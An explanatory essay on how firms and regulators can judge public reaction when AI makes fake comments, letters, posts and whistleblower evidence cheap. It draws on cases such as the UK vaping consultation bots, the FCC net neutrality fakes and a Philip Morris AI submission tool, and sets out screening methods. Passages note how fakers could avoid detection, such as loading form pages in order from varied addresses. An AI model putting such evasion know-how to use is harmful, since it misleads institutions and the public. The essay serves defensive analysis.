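# How institutions should weigh public reaction when AI can fabricate it

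## What public reaction can and cannot tell an institution

Firms, regulators and other institutions watch how the public responds to what they do or propose, and many change course when the response is hostile. They rely on *reaction signals*, meaning anything they read as evidence of public feeling, such as posts, comments, letters, petitions, complaints, poll answers and lost sales. People faked these signals long before generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request), but AI has made it easier. Fake signals can make a minority view look like the majority view. In a 2023 UK consultation on smoking and vaping, 81.3% of all responses appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. After officials removed submissions from bots (software posing as respondents), 79.6% of the remaining responses supported restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes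 Consultation* (2026).

Public reactions differ in who starts the exchange and how much people give up to express them. Consultations and polls are ways to request responses, and in a poll the researcher also picks whom to ask. Posts, letters and petitions are unsolicited. Customers who stop buying give something up, which makes lost sales harder to fake, but the firm may not know whether anger, price or a rival product caused the fall in revenue.

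### Authenticity and representativeness

An institution facing a hostile reaction needs to know its *authenticity* and *representativeness*. A signal is authentic if the person it appears to come from is real and knowingly sent it. A reaction is representative if the opinions of those who reacted resemble those of the population the institution needs to know about. Depending on the decision, that population may be all residents, a product's paying customers, or the few hundred businesses that a rule would bind.

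A reaction can pass either test and fail the other.

| | Representative | Unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | Randomly chosen residents answer a survey, and the people who decline hold much the same views as those who answer. | Real people who chose to answer the UK vaping consultation, a group much more middle-aged than the country. |
| **Fabricated** | Hypothetical: a lobbyist invents 10,000 letters, and the share opposing a plan happens to match the share of the public that opposes it. | The bot submissions to the UK vaping consultation, nearly all of them against restrictions on disposable vapes. |

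The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that people aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals who gave valid responses, compared with 26% of the population. This mismatch is a reason to doubt the 79.6% figure but doesn't prove it wrong, because respondents can differ from the population in age without differing in opinion.

An institution that discovers 10,000 forged letters against its plan learns something about the forger but almost nothing about public opinion. Discounting the letters removes a reason to believe that people object, but it isn't evidence that they approve. They may dislike the plan just as much as the letters implied.

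### Fabrication, amplification, campaigns and spontaneous reactions

A *fabricated message* is one that no real person knowingly sent. The supposed author may not exist, or may not know about it. A report by Steven J. Balla and colleagues on comments to US federal agencies calls comments "malattributed" if they carry the name of someone who did not submit them. According to The Living Library's summary, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, the report treats computer-generated comments as a separate category. This distinction is useful because a person can ask a chatbot for a letter, read it, agree with it and send it. That letter is not fabricated under the definition above, even if an AI detector flags it.

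*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Most involved ordinary users acting in good faith, but a few involved organised adversarial campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations.

Bots can also *amplify* a real person's complaint by liking, reposting or copying it, so that it appears to have support it doesn't have. An institution should still consider the complaint, but it should not use the number of likes, reposts or copies to judge how many people share it.

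An *organised campaign* consists of real people knowingly sending messages that a group has prompted or drafted. If 10,000 people sign the same letter, the institution has received one argument that all of them chose to endorse. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests counting duplicate form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, but not treating each as independent technical evidence. *Pro democracy groups and leaders urge federal agencies not to silence public*, a statement from the US advocacy group Free Press, objects to any rule that groups mass comments with fraudulent ones. The objection is sound because the senders are real people who mean what they send.

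In a *spontaneous reaction*, people respond without anyone organising them. The reaction is genuine, but the people who respond may differ from those who stay silent.

Of these four, only the fabricated message is entirely false. It provides no evidence that anyone holds the view, and nobody chose to express it. Amplification gives a false count of the people expressing a view, while an organised campaign at most overstates how independently they reached it.

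Two further terms can apply to any of these kinds. *Coordination* means accounts acting together in ways that independent people rarely would, whether or not software runs them. *Astroturfing* means making a sponsored campaign look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. It falsifies the origin of a reaction, whether the people involved are real or invented. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from a template that the tobacco and vaping industry had supplied. A shared template shows who wrote the words, but the people who sent them may still agree with them.

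A European case from 2026 falls between genuine and fabricated public reaction. The European Commission asked for views on its tobacco laws, and the tobacco company Philip Morris International put up posters in tobacco shops with codes that led customers to an online tool. Users answered questions about their smoking and their opinions, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. Dutch journalists traced 370 responses to the tool with high confidence, and only six of those supported tighter rules, according to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s* (2026). All but one of the "important aspects" that users could pick from produced arguments against stricter regulation. The National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, reports in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) that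 in at least 50 cases the tool added arguments the user had not selected, and that the company's name appeared only in small print.

In *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, Gore-Langton (2026) called the responses "fake". According to Torbidoni (2026), in *Due testate olandesi accusano Philip Morris di aver 'truccato' con l'IA*, the company replied that it was making it easier for people to take part. Neither description quite fits. A smoker who scanned the code, answered the questions and pressed "send" took part in an organised campaign, and the small print gave that campaign a strong element of astroturfing. The smoker's opposition is probably authentic, but the extra arguments are weak evidence of what the smoker thinks. Because the company recruited in tobacco shops, the total could not have represented Europeans in general, even if the smokers had freely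 chosen every word.

### Why institutions consult reaction at all

Public reactions are often unrepresentative, but institutions still have reason to read them. Besides a count of opinions, they can provide facts and arguments, show how strongly people feel, and help predict what people will do. Fabrication makes some of this information much less reliable than the rest.

Fabrication undermines arguments least, because an institution can check them without knowing who made them. If a commenter claims that a draft rule contradicts an existing statute, the institution can compare the two, whether the commenter is a person or a bot. Courts offer some evidence that checking works. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined civil complaints that people filed in US federal courts without a lawyer, and estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on standard forms bore signs of AI drafting. The flagged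 complaints cited far more authorities than the others, but courts dismissed them at a higher rate, and they won no more often. First-time filers were over-represented among those who filed them, so AI may not have caused the poor results. Still, judges who read for merit did not reward the extra citations.

Checking takes time, however. Schmitz and colleagues note that some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Although fabrication cannot make a bad argument good, it can produce more pages than staff can read, which may cause them to miss a good argument.

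Anyone can check a published statistic or a test result, but personal testimony is harder to verify. "I stopped smoking because of flavoured vapes" is useful to a regulator only if it is true of a real person. Zaruk, in *EU Nicotine Consultations*, argues from a pro-vaping standpoint that policymakers should listen to the experiences of former smokers and vape shops. He has a point, however little the number of responses shows, because a few true accounts can reveal an effect that officials had missed. But the institution has to establish that the witnesses exist, and it has to avoid treating the number of accounts as a measure of public opinion. When the UK government asked whether respondents had evidence about non-nicotine vapes, 17.8% said they did, and the government warned in its published response that the figure did not measure how many thought the products harmful.

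The effort put into a message used to show how strongly the sender felt. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies signalling theory, a branch of economics, to AI-written messages. The theory holds that a signal is more credible when it takes more effort or money to send. A careful three-page letter from a customer once suggested an evening's work, but with AI it may now take perhaps a minute. Length and polish therefore no longer separate furious customers from mildly annoyed ones, even when every sender is real.

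Forecasts of behaviour ("I will cancel my subscription") are a little more useful, because the institution can compare the threats with what happens. Threats from invented customers will not lead to cancellations. Real customers do not always carry out their threats either, so the comparison is worth making even when the reaction is genuine.

Fabrication does the most damage to the count of comments, because each fake adds one to the total and the total doesn't show which comments are fake. An author at the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, has argued that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of public views and preferences. If an agency can show that the comments are authentic, that is a fair argument, at least for treating them as evidence that many people care.

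### Why cheap fabrication lowers the weight of volume

Many institutions treat sheer volume as a reason to believe that a backlash is real. How good a reason it is depends on how often the same volume would turn up without one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence exact. Write B for a real backlash, meaning widespread and genuine objection among the people who matter to the decision, and F for a flood of hostile messages. Then:

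P(B given F) = P(F given B) × P(B) ÷ [P(F given B) × P(B) + P(F given no B) × P(no B)]

Suppose that 10% of an institution's announcements provoke a real backlash, and that a flood of criticism follows 80% of those announcements and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 announcements, 100 provoke a real backlash, and 80 of those are followed by a flood. The other 900 lead to 45 floods. So 80 of the 125 floods reflect a real backlash, and seeing a flood raises the probability of a real backlash from 10% to 64%.

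Now suppose fabrication becomes easy enough that floods appear after 40% of the announcements without a real backlash. Those 900 announcements then bring 360 floods instead of 45. Real backlashes account for only 80 of the 440 total floods, so the probability that a flood reflects a real backlash is 18%.

| | Floods in other cases | Floods per 1,000 announcements | Of which real backlashes | Probability that a flood is real |
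|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly fabrication | 5% | 125 | 80 | 64% |
| Cheap fabrication | 40% | 440 | 80 | 18% |

Real backlashes are the same in both rows, but a flood used to be 16 times as likely with a backlash as without one, and is now only twice as likely. Even if fakers also joined in whenever a backlash was real, so that every real backlash produced a flood, the probability that a flood reflected a real backlash would still be only 22%. A bigger flood isn't necessarily stronger evidence either, if a million messages cost little more to fake than ten thousand.

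A flood of reaction is still some evidence, since it raises the probability of a real backlash from 10% to 18%. A second, independent piece of evidence that is eight times as likely with a real backlash as without one would bring the probability back to 64%. The absence of a flood is also informative, lowering the probability to about 2% in the first case and 4% in the second.

These percentages are illustrative, and each institution would have to estimate its own. The direction of change is better supported. In 87% of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the mechanism was AI producing legally sophisticated text at little cost. Their method cannot show that AI caused the surges, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Most of those users were also sincere. When writing in becomes easier, honest people will send more messages, without any fabrication or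 increase in anger.

### Two ways to be wrong

An institution can act on a false signal, such as by withdrawing a policy over objections that few people hold, or dismiss a real one by treating genuine objections as the work of bots or lobbyists. In the example with cheap fabrication, an institution that gave way to every flood of objections would do so without cause 360 times in 1,000 announcements, up from 45, while one that ignored every flood would miss 80 real backlashes. Requiring stronger evidence before acting reduces unwarranted retreats but increases missed backlashes, so the right standard depends on how much harm each error would do.

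Misclassifying individual messages contributes to these errors. A *false positive*, in which a check classes a real person or genuine reaction as fake, pushes an institution towards dismissing real objections. A *false negative*, in which a check classes a fake as genuine, pushes it towards acting on invented ones. Even an institution that sorted every message correctly could still give way to a genuine reaction from a small and untypical minority.

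An accusation of fakery is easy to make and hard to disprove. When an EU consultation on tobacco taxes drew 18,480 responses, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman called the citizens who responded "corporate sock puppets". An opinion article in The Critic, a British magazine, replied that people answer consultations when a proposal affects their daily lives, and pointed to the 4.6 million responses to a 2018 EU consultation on daylight saving time. The comparison shows that a consultation can draw a large response without a conspiracy, but not that this one did. An official who wanted the tax would have had an obvious motive to believe Bregman without checking.

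## What AI can fabricate in each channel

News coverage often credits AI with floods of messages that came from simple scripts or stolen names. AI adds two abilities to those older methods. It can write thousands of messages that share no wording, and it can make supporting evidence, such as photographs and internal documents, within minutes. How much this helps a faker depends on the channel. Officials who read consultation comments have little besides the text to judge, while a social media post usually has to find an audience before it looks like a backlash. (AI can also fill in online surveys, which is a problem for pollsters.)

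### Consultation comments

The best-known flood of fake comments owed little to AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, received about 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not favour or block particular websites. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes software that swapped synonyms into a template, a much cruder technique than the language models that some later coverage blamed. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each could yield 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. An analysis that Weiss cites attributed more than 21 million of the comments to this kind of search-and-replace. Researchers also alleged that hundreds of thousands carried false names, some of them stolen from real people. Stealing names does not require AI, and the disputed emails to California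 air-quality regulators also raise the question of whether the people named had consented.

Weiss blames the flood on supporters of repeal. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, describes fakes on both sides, with more than 8 million comments from a campaign against net neutrality and 7 million from a single college student who favoured it. In both accounts, repetition exposed the fakes. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total.

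In October 2019, Weiss tested whether AI could produce comments without that weakness. He chose a federal website that was collecting views on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states. It produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, picked the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them over four days. The website accepted all of them, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments it received. He put the cost at less than $100. When the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

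Weiss then asked 108 paid online workers to sort a sample of his comments from others in the same consultation. All of them had first passed a short test with more obvious machine text. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. The breakdown is more informative than the average:

| | Readers answered "bot" | Readers answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss's machine-written comments | 31% | 69% |
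| Other people's comments | 33% | 67% |

Readers judged about two-thirds of the comments to be human, whether a person or an AI wrote them. An official who deleted every comment these readers thought was fake would have removed a slightly larger share of the real comments than of the fake ones. Typos, capital letters and leftover template text such as "[Insert Comment Here]" seem to have led readers to mistake some real comments for fake ones.

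The test has several limits. Weiss discarded about half the comments he read, so the workers who took the test never saw GPT-2's unfiltered output. They were not agency staff, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, all of which were shorter than 500 characters. A Medicaid specialist with more time might have done better. Agency staff can also compare a whole batch of comments, whereas the workers judged them one by one. Because Weiss withdrew the comments, nobody knows whether they would have influenced the decision.

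Newer models have removed most of the work that Weiss had to do. GPT-2 needed thousands of examples to stay on the subject, and a person had to discard its failures. A current chatbot can write a relevant comment from a short instruction, and the Philip Morris tool did so from a smoker's answers. Personal experience is now easy to invent too, though even GPT-2 could do some of this. One of Weiss's comments was written as if by a social worker with 35 years in the job.

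### Letters to officials

Kreps and Kriner ran a larger test on US state legislators in 2020 and published it in 2023. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on those letters and used it to write new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 legislators, about five each, split evenly between student and AI letters. The researchers assumed that busy offices would ignore plainly robotic messages, so a lower reply rate for the AI letters would suggest that staff could recognize them.

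The offices answered 17.3% of the student letters and 15.4% of the AI letters, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Kreps and Kriner's Brookings article reports that the gap varied by subject. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. The AI letters had a slightly higher rate on education, though that difference could have been chance. Their rate was about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. With some 16,000 emails of each kind, the overall gap of 1.9 points is probably real, so GPT-3's letters were slightly less convincing than the students'.

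However, the students' letters were also fabricated. They came from research assistants, and no constituent had chosen to send them. The experiment therefore compared two ways of writing fake mail, and legislators' offices answered both kinds. It included no genuine letters, so it can't show whether staff treat real constituents differently from invented ones.

A reply is also an imprecise measure of whether an office believed a letter was genuine. Some offices may send everyone a standard answer, and others may ignore letters they think are genuine. A reply does not show that the letter changed a legislator's mind or vote, either.

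Some of the AI letters contained telltale errors. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Another started as a letter from a rifle owner and then became muddled about which side it supported. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such errors, and for letters that mention nothing specific to the district. They expected the errors to become rarer as models improved, and that has happened. Missing local detail is also a poor test, because many real people leave it out, especially when they copy a campaign's template.

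### Social posts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the most prominent warning about social media. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, work across platforms and need little human oversight. It argues that one operator could run thousands of these accounts and make a view seem to have support in communities that have no connection with each other. People who judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it might then adopt that view.

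All of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they call the harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and make money. They cite related evidence, but none of it measures a swarm changing public opinion. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory settings. In recent research, people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. Deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

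In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that paid people to run fake accounts, posted heavily on Twitter about the US election. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who use the agency as an example, respond that it was also trying to spread distrust, and that AI isn't limited by the cost and speed of human staff. They may be right about AI, but cheaper posts would reach more people only if cost was what kept the audience small.

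Reports from AI developers suggest that fabricated posts often aren't widely seen. OpenAI regularly describes covert operations that used ChatGPT before it banned their accounts. In its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably explained the difference. In August 2026, it reported on a Russian operation that had placed AI-written comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn and had apparently reached relatively small audiences.

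A case from June 2026 is closer to the kind of backlash a firm or regulator might face. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images about data centres driving up household electricity bills. The operators posed as Americans and linked to real news stories. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement. The company placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

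OpenAI's business depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how people see critics of data centres. Its account is fairly restrained, though. It calls the operation a failure and accepts that the operation exploited concerns Americans already had.

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went further and relied on more than AI-written posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian group that controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America, and an Iranian group that invented journalists. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, yet the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to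 an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they used it to create fake leaked documents, but that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had a motive to exaggerate.

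These reports probably understate how much fabrication goes on. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own models. It noted in its June report that China's strategy for such work favours open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. The operations OpenAI misses may also be more skilful than the ones it catches.

Institutions also should not be too reassured by small audiences. If an institution's software collects and classifies posts by keyword, a post that nobody reads still adds one to the total. A thousand ignored posts could therefore mislead a company about its customers.

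### Complaints and whistleblower accounts

OpenAI has been the target of fabricated complaints. From late 2025, a group of accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says that the claims were entirely false and that the accounts were probably part of one of the Chinese networks in its June report. The accounts had few or no followers, and X suspended them independently. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had written the complaints. A person or another company's model may have written them, so the case is weak evidence about AI.

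Fake complaints can also go straight to a platform's moderators. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) mentions a Chinese operation that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts. Here too, AI may have mattered less than the supply of accounts, since reporting someone takes little writing.

A single whistleblower with good evidence can be enough without a crowd. In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company accused it of cheating customers and drivers. The user alleged that the company slowed down standard orders to make priority orders look faster, and gave drivers a "desperation score" so it could offer the neediest ones worse-paid work. The post gained about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot drew more than 36 million views on X.

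In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, technology journalist Casey Newton describes contacting the author, who sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and then an 18-page "confidential" paper. The paper was full of charts and formulas and appeared to confirm every accusation, and Newton admits it fooled him at first. He grew suspicious when the author pressed him about publication and could not name a colleague who might help explain the paper. He uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can recognise a hidden watermark in images it has made. The check indicated that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app they were using.

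The watermark establishes only the badge's origin. Newton believes that AI wrote the paper as well, and a former engineer at a ride-hailing company told him that real firms don't write documents like it. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) also calls the Reddit post AI-generated, but the evidence that Newton published doesn't establish that. The post could have spread just as far if a person had written it, and AI made the difference only later, when a journalist asked for proof. Newton writes that he would once have trusted such a document largely because of the time it must have taken to produce, but that the paper now takes minutes and the badge takes seconds.

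Some readers on Reddit noticed that the post was in much better English than the author's replies, and others doubted that a software engineer would rely on library wifi to hide his identity. But these doubts spread while the post was already collecting millions of views. Newton's investigation took about a weekend, even though he could question the author directly.

DoorDash and Uber responded without waiting for proof. Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, wrote on X that the post was not about his company and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. DoorDash also published an explanation of how it works, partly so that AI chatbots would find it. Andrew Macdonald, an Uber executive, said that the post was "definitively not about us" and that he suspected someone had made it up. Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, who runs corporate affairs at DoorDash, told Axios that the company would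 have responded the same way if it had known about the hoax, because millions of people were reading the claims regardless of who had written them. That is a reasonable argument for a quick denial, which does little harm if the accusation turns out to be false, but it would not justify changing how the company pays its drivers.

The public's anger may have been authentic even though the evidence was fabricated. Nobody has shown that bots supplied the upvotes, and the accusations were believable because delivery companies had been in trouble before. Newton recalls that DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and that Uber had run a secret system to evade law enforcement. Los Deliveristas Unidos, which represents delivery workers in New York, told the trade publication Restaurant Business that the claims "fit a pattern delivery workers know all too well". A company that dismissed the whole episode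 as an AI hoax would have been right about the badge but could have missed a grievance its own drivers held.

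## Screening consultation responses for fakes

An agency that runs a consultation can rarely question each respondent, as Newton questioned his supposed whistleblower, but it can compare all the responses and, if it keeps them, the records of how each one arrived. A fake that looks ordinary on its own may stand out once staff see that 5,000 other responses came from the same place in the same hour.

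### The order of work

Before deleting any responses, staff should save an unaltered copy of every one, with its time of arrival, its IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the respondent's path through the online form. Without that copy, nobody can restore a response deleted by mistake or check the screening later. Privacy law may limit how long an agency can keep this data, so the agency should check the limits before the consultation opens.

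The next step is to group texts that share wording. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method splits each text into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. Two 20-word comments that differ by one word in the middle have 18 runs each. They share 15 runs out of 21 distinct ones, so they score 15 ÷ 21, or 0.71. If three well-spaced words differ, the score falls to 9 ÷ 27, or 0.33. A cut-off of 0.7 would group the first pair but not the second, so a high cut-off can miss comments made by software that swaps synonyms into a template. Staff should try several cut-offs and read a sample from each group.

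Grouping similar messages shows which ones probably share a source, but a charity's form letter produces the same kind of cluster as a forger's script. Comments that an AI model wrote one at a time, like those Weiss submitted to the Medicaid consultation, may not form a cluster.

Labelling AI-written responses as a group is better than deleting them. Dutch journalists analysed more than 65,000 of the 88,000 responses to the 2026 EU tobacco consultation and classed 22,500 of them, or 35%, as entirely AI-written, according to the National Committee Against Smoking. The share was 68% in France, and NL Times put it at nearly three-quarters in the Netherlands. Most of these responses came through the Philip Morris tool, so deleting them would have discarded the views of real smokers. Labelling them keeps those views in the consultation and shows how much of the total one company had shaped.

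Institutions can also check when responses arrived. *Attack of the bots* describes an online survey of men who have sex with men that drew 13 responses in six months. After the link appeared on social media in February 2023, more than 500 responses arrived in one hour and more than 2,000 in a day. The early answers were thoughtful and came mostly from within 30 miles of the recruitment site. Of the later respondents, 24 gave an identical answer to a question about how using apps made them feel.

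A burst of responses proves little by itself, because a campaign's email or a popular post can also bring in many real people at once. In 2017, the FCC falsely blamed a cyberattack for one such surge. A burst is stronger evidence of fakes when it appears with other clues. In *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, a survey about a long-burning fire in Tustin, California, researchers found bursts together with very fast completion, matching start times and email addresses that followed a pattern. Earlier teams had used nonsensical written answers to spot bots, but the bots in this survey gave answers that made sense.

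Thousands of responses from one network address may come from a script, but they may also come from a university, a mobile network or a campaign website that forwards its supporters' messages. Answers that the form should not have allowed are harder to explain innocently. If a form shows question 12 only to people who answered "yes" to question 11, a response that answers question 12 but leaves question 11 blank did not come from someone filling in the form in the normal way. A careful faker can avoid this mistake by having software load each page in order, so a normal sequence of answers doesn't prove that the respondent is human.

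After flagging suspect responses, the agency should report the results twice, once with every response counted and once without the flagged ones. If staff are unsure about a large group of responses, a third set of figures can show whether the conclusion depends on that group.

The agency should also publish the rule it used, how many responses each clue flagged, and how often the rule seems to go wrong. Staff can estimate the errors by checking random samples of both accepted and rejected responses, for instance by asking the named authors whether they sent them (a callback audit). The rule should ignore the opinion expressed, because if opposition counts as a sign of a bot, the responses flagged as bots will tend to oppose the plan whether or not they are fake. Publishing exact thresholds would help future fakers, so there is a case for showing those only to an independent auditor.

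### The UK's 2023 vaping consultation

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 consultation responses in eight weeks. It flagged 90,835 as automated and analysed the remaining 27,921. The government described the signs of automation in general terms. The flagged data didn't fit the path people follow when completing the form by hand, and the responses were often duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few network addresses.

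Public health researchers Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained more detail through a freedom of information request and published a study in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that every flagged response had ticked boxes but no written comments. All but two answered just three questions, in a consultation that had 71 according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of industry lobbying. Over 99.9% of those responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

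One such response could easily be genuine, since the form let people skip most questions and a vaper who cared only about disposables might answer just that question. It is far less plausible that 90,000 people did so independently, through a few network addresses, in ways the form did not allow. The flags are therefore convincing for the group as a whole, though some of the flagged responses probably came from real people.

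The bots reversed the apparent result, but far fewer would have been enough to obscure it. Maani and Gilmore calculated 81.3% opposition in the unscreened total, which implies that about 26,850 of the accepted respondents answered this question. Roughly 21,370 of them supported restrictions and 4,830 opposed them, so about 16,500 undetected fake objections would have produced a tie.

| Responses counted | Support restrictions | Oppose restrictions | Don't know |
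|---|---|---|---|
| Everything received | about 18% | 81.3% | under 1% |
| Flagged responses removed | 79.6% | 18% | 2.4% |
| Hypothetical: 16,500 fakes missed | about 49% | about 49% | under 2% |

If all 27,921 accepted respondents answered the question, about 17,200 fake responses would have produced a tie. The department found more than five times that many, so a filter that caught 80% of the bots would still have left opponents of the restrictions slightly ahead.

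A department spokesperson said that its controls "worked effectively in this case". They worked against crude software, but nobody knows how many better-made fakes are among the 27,921. Software that completed the form page by page, from varied addresses, over the full eight weeks would have left none of the clues the department described.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's flags. The department refused their first request, for all the responses, on grounds of cost. They then asked only for the responses it had identified as coming from bots. It eventually released the answers but withheld the metadata (such as times and network addresses) and the demographic data under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. The researchers could therefore read the flagged responses, but could not see most of the evidence that had led the department to flag them. The University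 of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) credits the two researchers in its subtitle with finding that bots generated 76% of the responses, but the department made that classification.

They also could not identify who sent the responses. They think the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, consistent with the tobacco industry's past conduct. The case for coordination is strong, but the link to the industry is much weaker. Among accepted respondents who declared ties to the tobacco industry, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. Cigarette makers may have welcomed limits on a cheap rival product. This evidence is also weak, because the group was small and anyone running a secret bot campaign would be unlikely to declare their industry ties.

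The study also never established that the bots used AI. The Guardian called them "AI bots", as did the headline of Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*, but Maani and Gilmore wrote only of bots and automated responses. The flagged submissions contained no text, so a language model would have had nothing to write, and a short script could have ticked the same three boxes 90,000 times. An agency that bought software to detect AI writing would have caught none of these responses with it, while a limit on submissions from each address might have stopped many.

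Maani and Gilmore recommend stronger bot screening and explicit questions about conflicts of interest. They say address limits and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software) might help. Azzurra Moores of Demos, a British think tank, warned that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. An agency could reduce the burden on real people by adding a puzzle only when traffic looks abnormal.

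### The fake net neutrality comments

The US net neutrality consultation of 2017 shows how much more an investigator can learn with legal powers. *AG Report* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) says that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake and that the fakes came from both sides.

About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repealing net neutrality rules. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of major internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on the campaign that produced them. The coalition hired six lead generators, which are companies that collect consumers' details for marketers. They were supposed to recruit willing commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead fabricated responses and attached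 real consumers' names without consent. The campaign spent about 49 cents per fake comment, while Weiss spent less than 10 cents per comment two years later.

That leaves more than 9 million fakes in favour of net neutrality, most of them from the college student whom Kreps and Kriner mention. The student used invented identities, which an agency may be able to expose by checking whether the names and addresses exist. Stolen identities pass that check, and using them also wrongs the people whose names appear in a public record.

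James could prove what the lead generators did but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Her office therefore did not find that they had broken New York law, although it wrote that their conduct "raises serious concerns", Law&Crime reports. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The industry wanted many comments, and paying contractors to deliver them gave the contractors a reason to fabricate them. An agency that receives a bulk submission should ask how the sponsor obtained consent, even when the agency has no reason to doubt the sponsor's honesty.

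Grouping comments by text can count genuine ones as fake. The attorney general's total is some 3 million lower than the count of search-and-replace comments that Weiss cites. The two counts used different methods, so the gap is only suggestive, but some of those 3 million comments probably came from real people using a campaign's wording.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. It wrote in its order that it had not relied on comments without substance, or on identical messages that merely supported or opposed the proposal. If that is true, the fakes could not have changed the decision, however many there were. But ignoring them does nothing for the people whose names the contractors used, and outsiders cannot check what influenced the commissioners.

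### Templates, vouchers and form letters

Organised campaigns can look much like these frauds in the data, but an agency should keep their messages and report how many people endorsed each template.

Some Australian vaping submissions reused industry text, and the study that Davey reported found that the campaign behind them had bypassed the consultation's requirement to declare conflicts of interest. A vape user with no financial ties can truthfully declare no conflict while submitting text a company wrote. Institutions would learn more by asking "Did anyone give you text to use, or offer you anything for responding?" than by asking only about funding.

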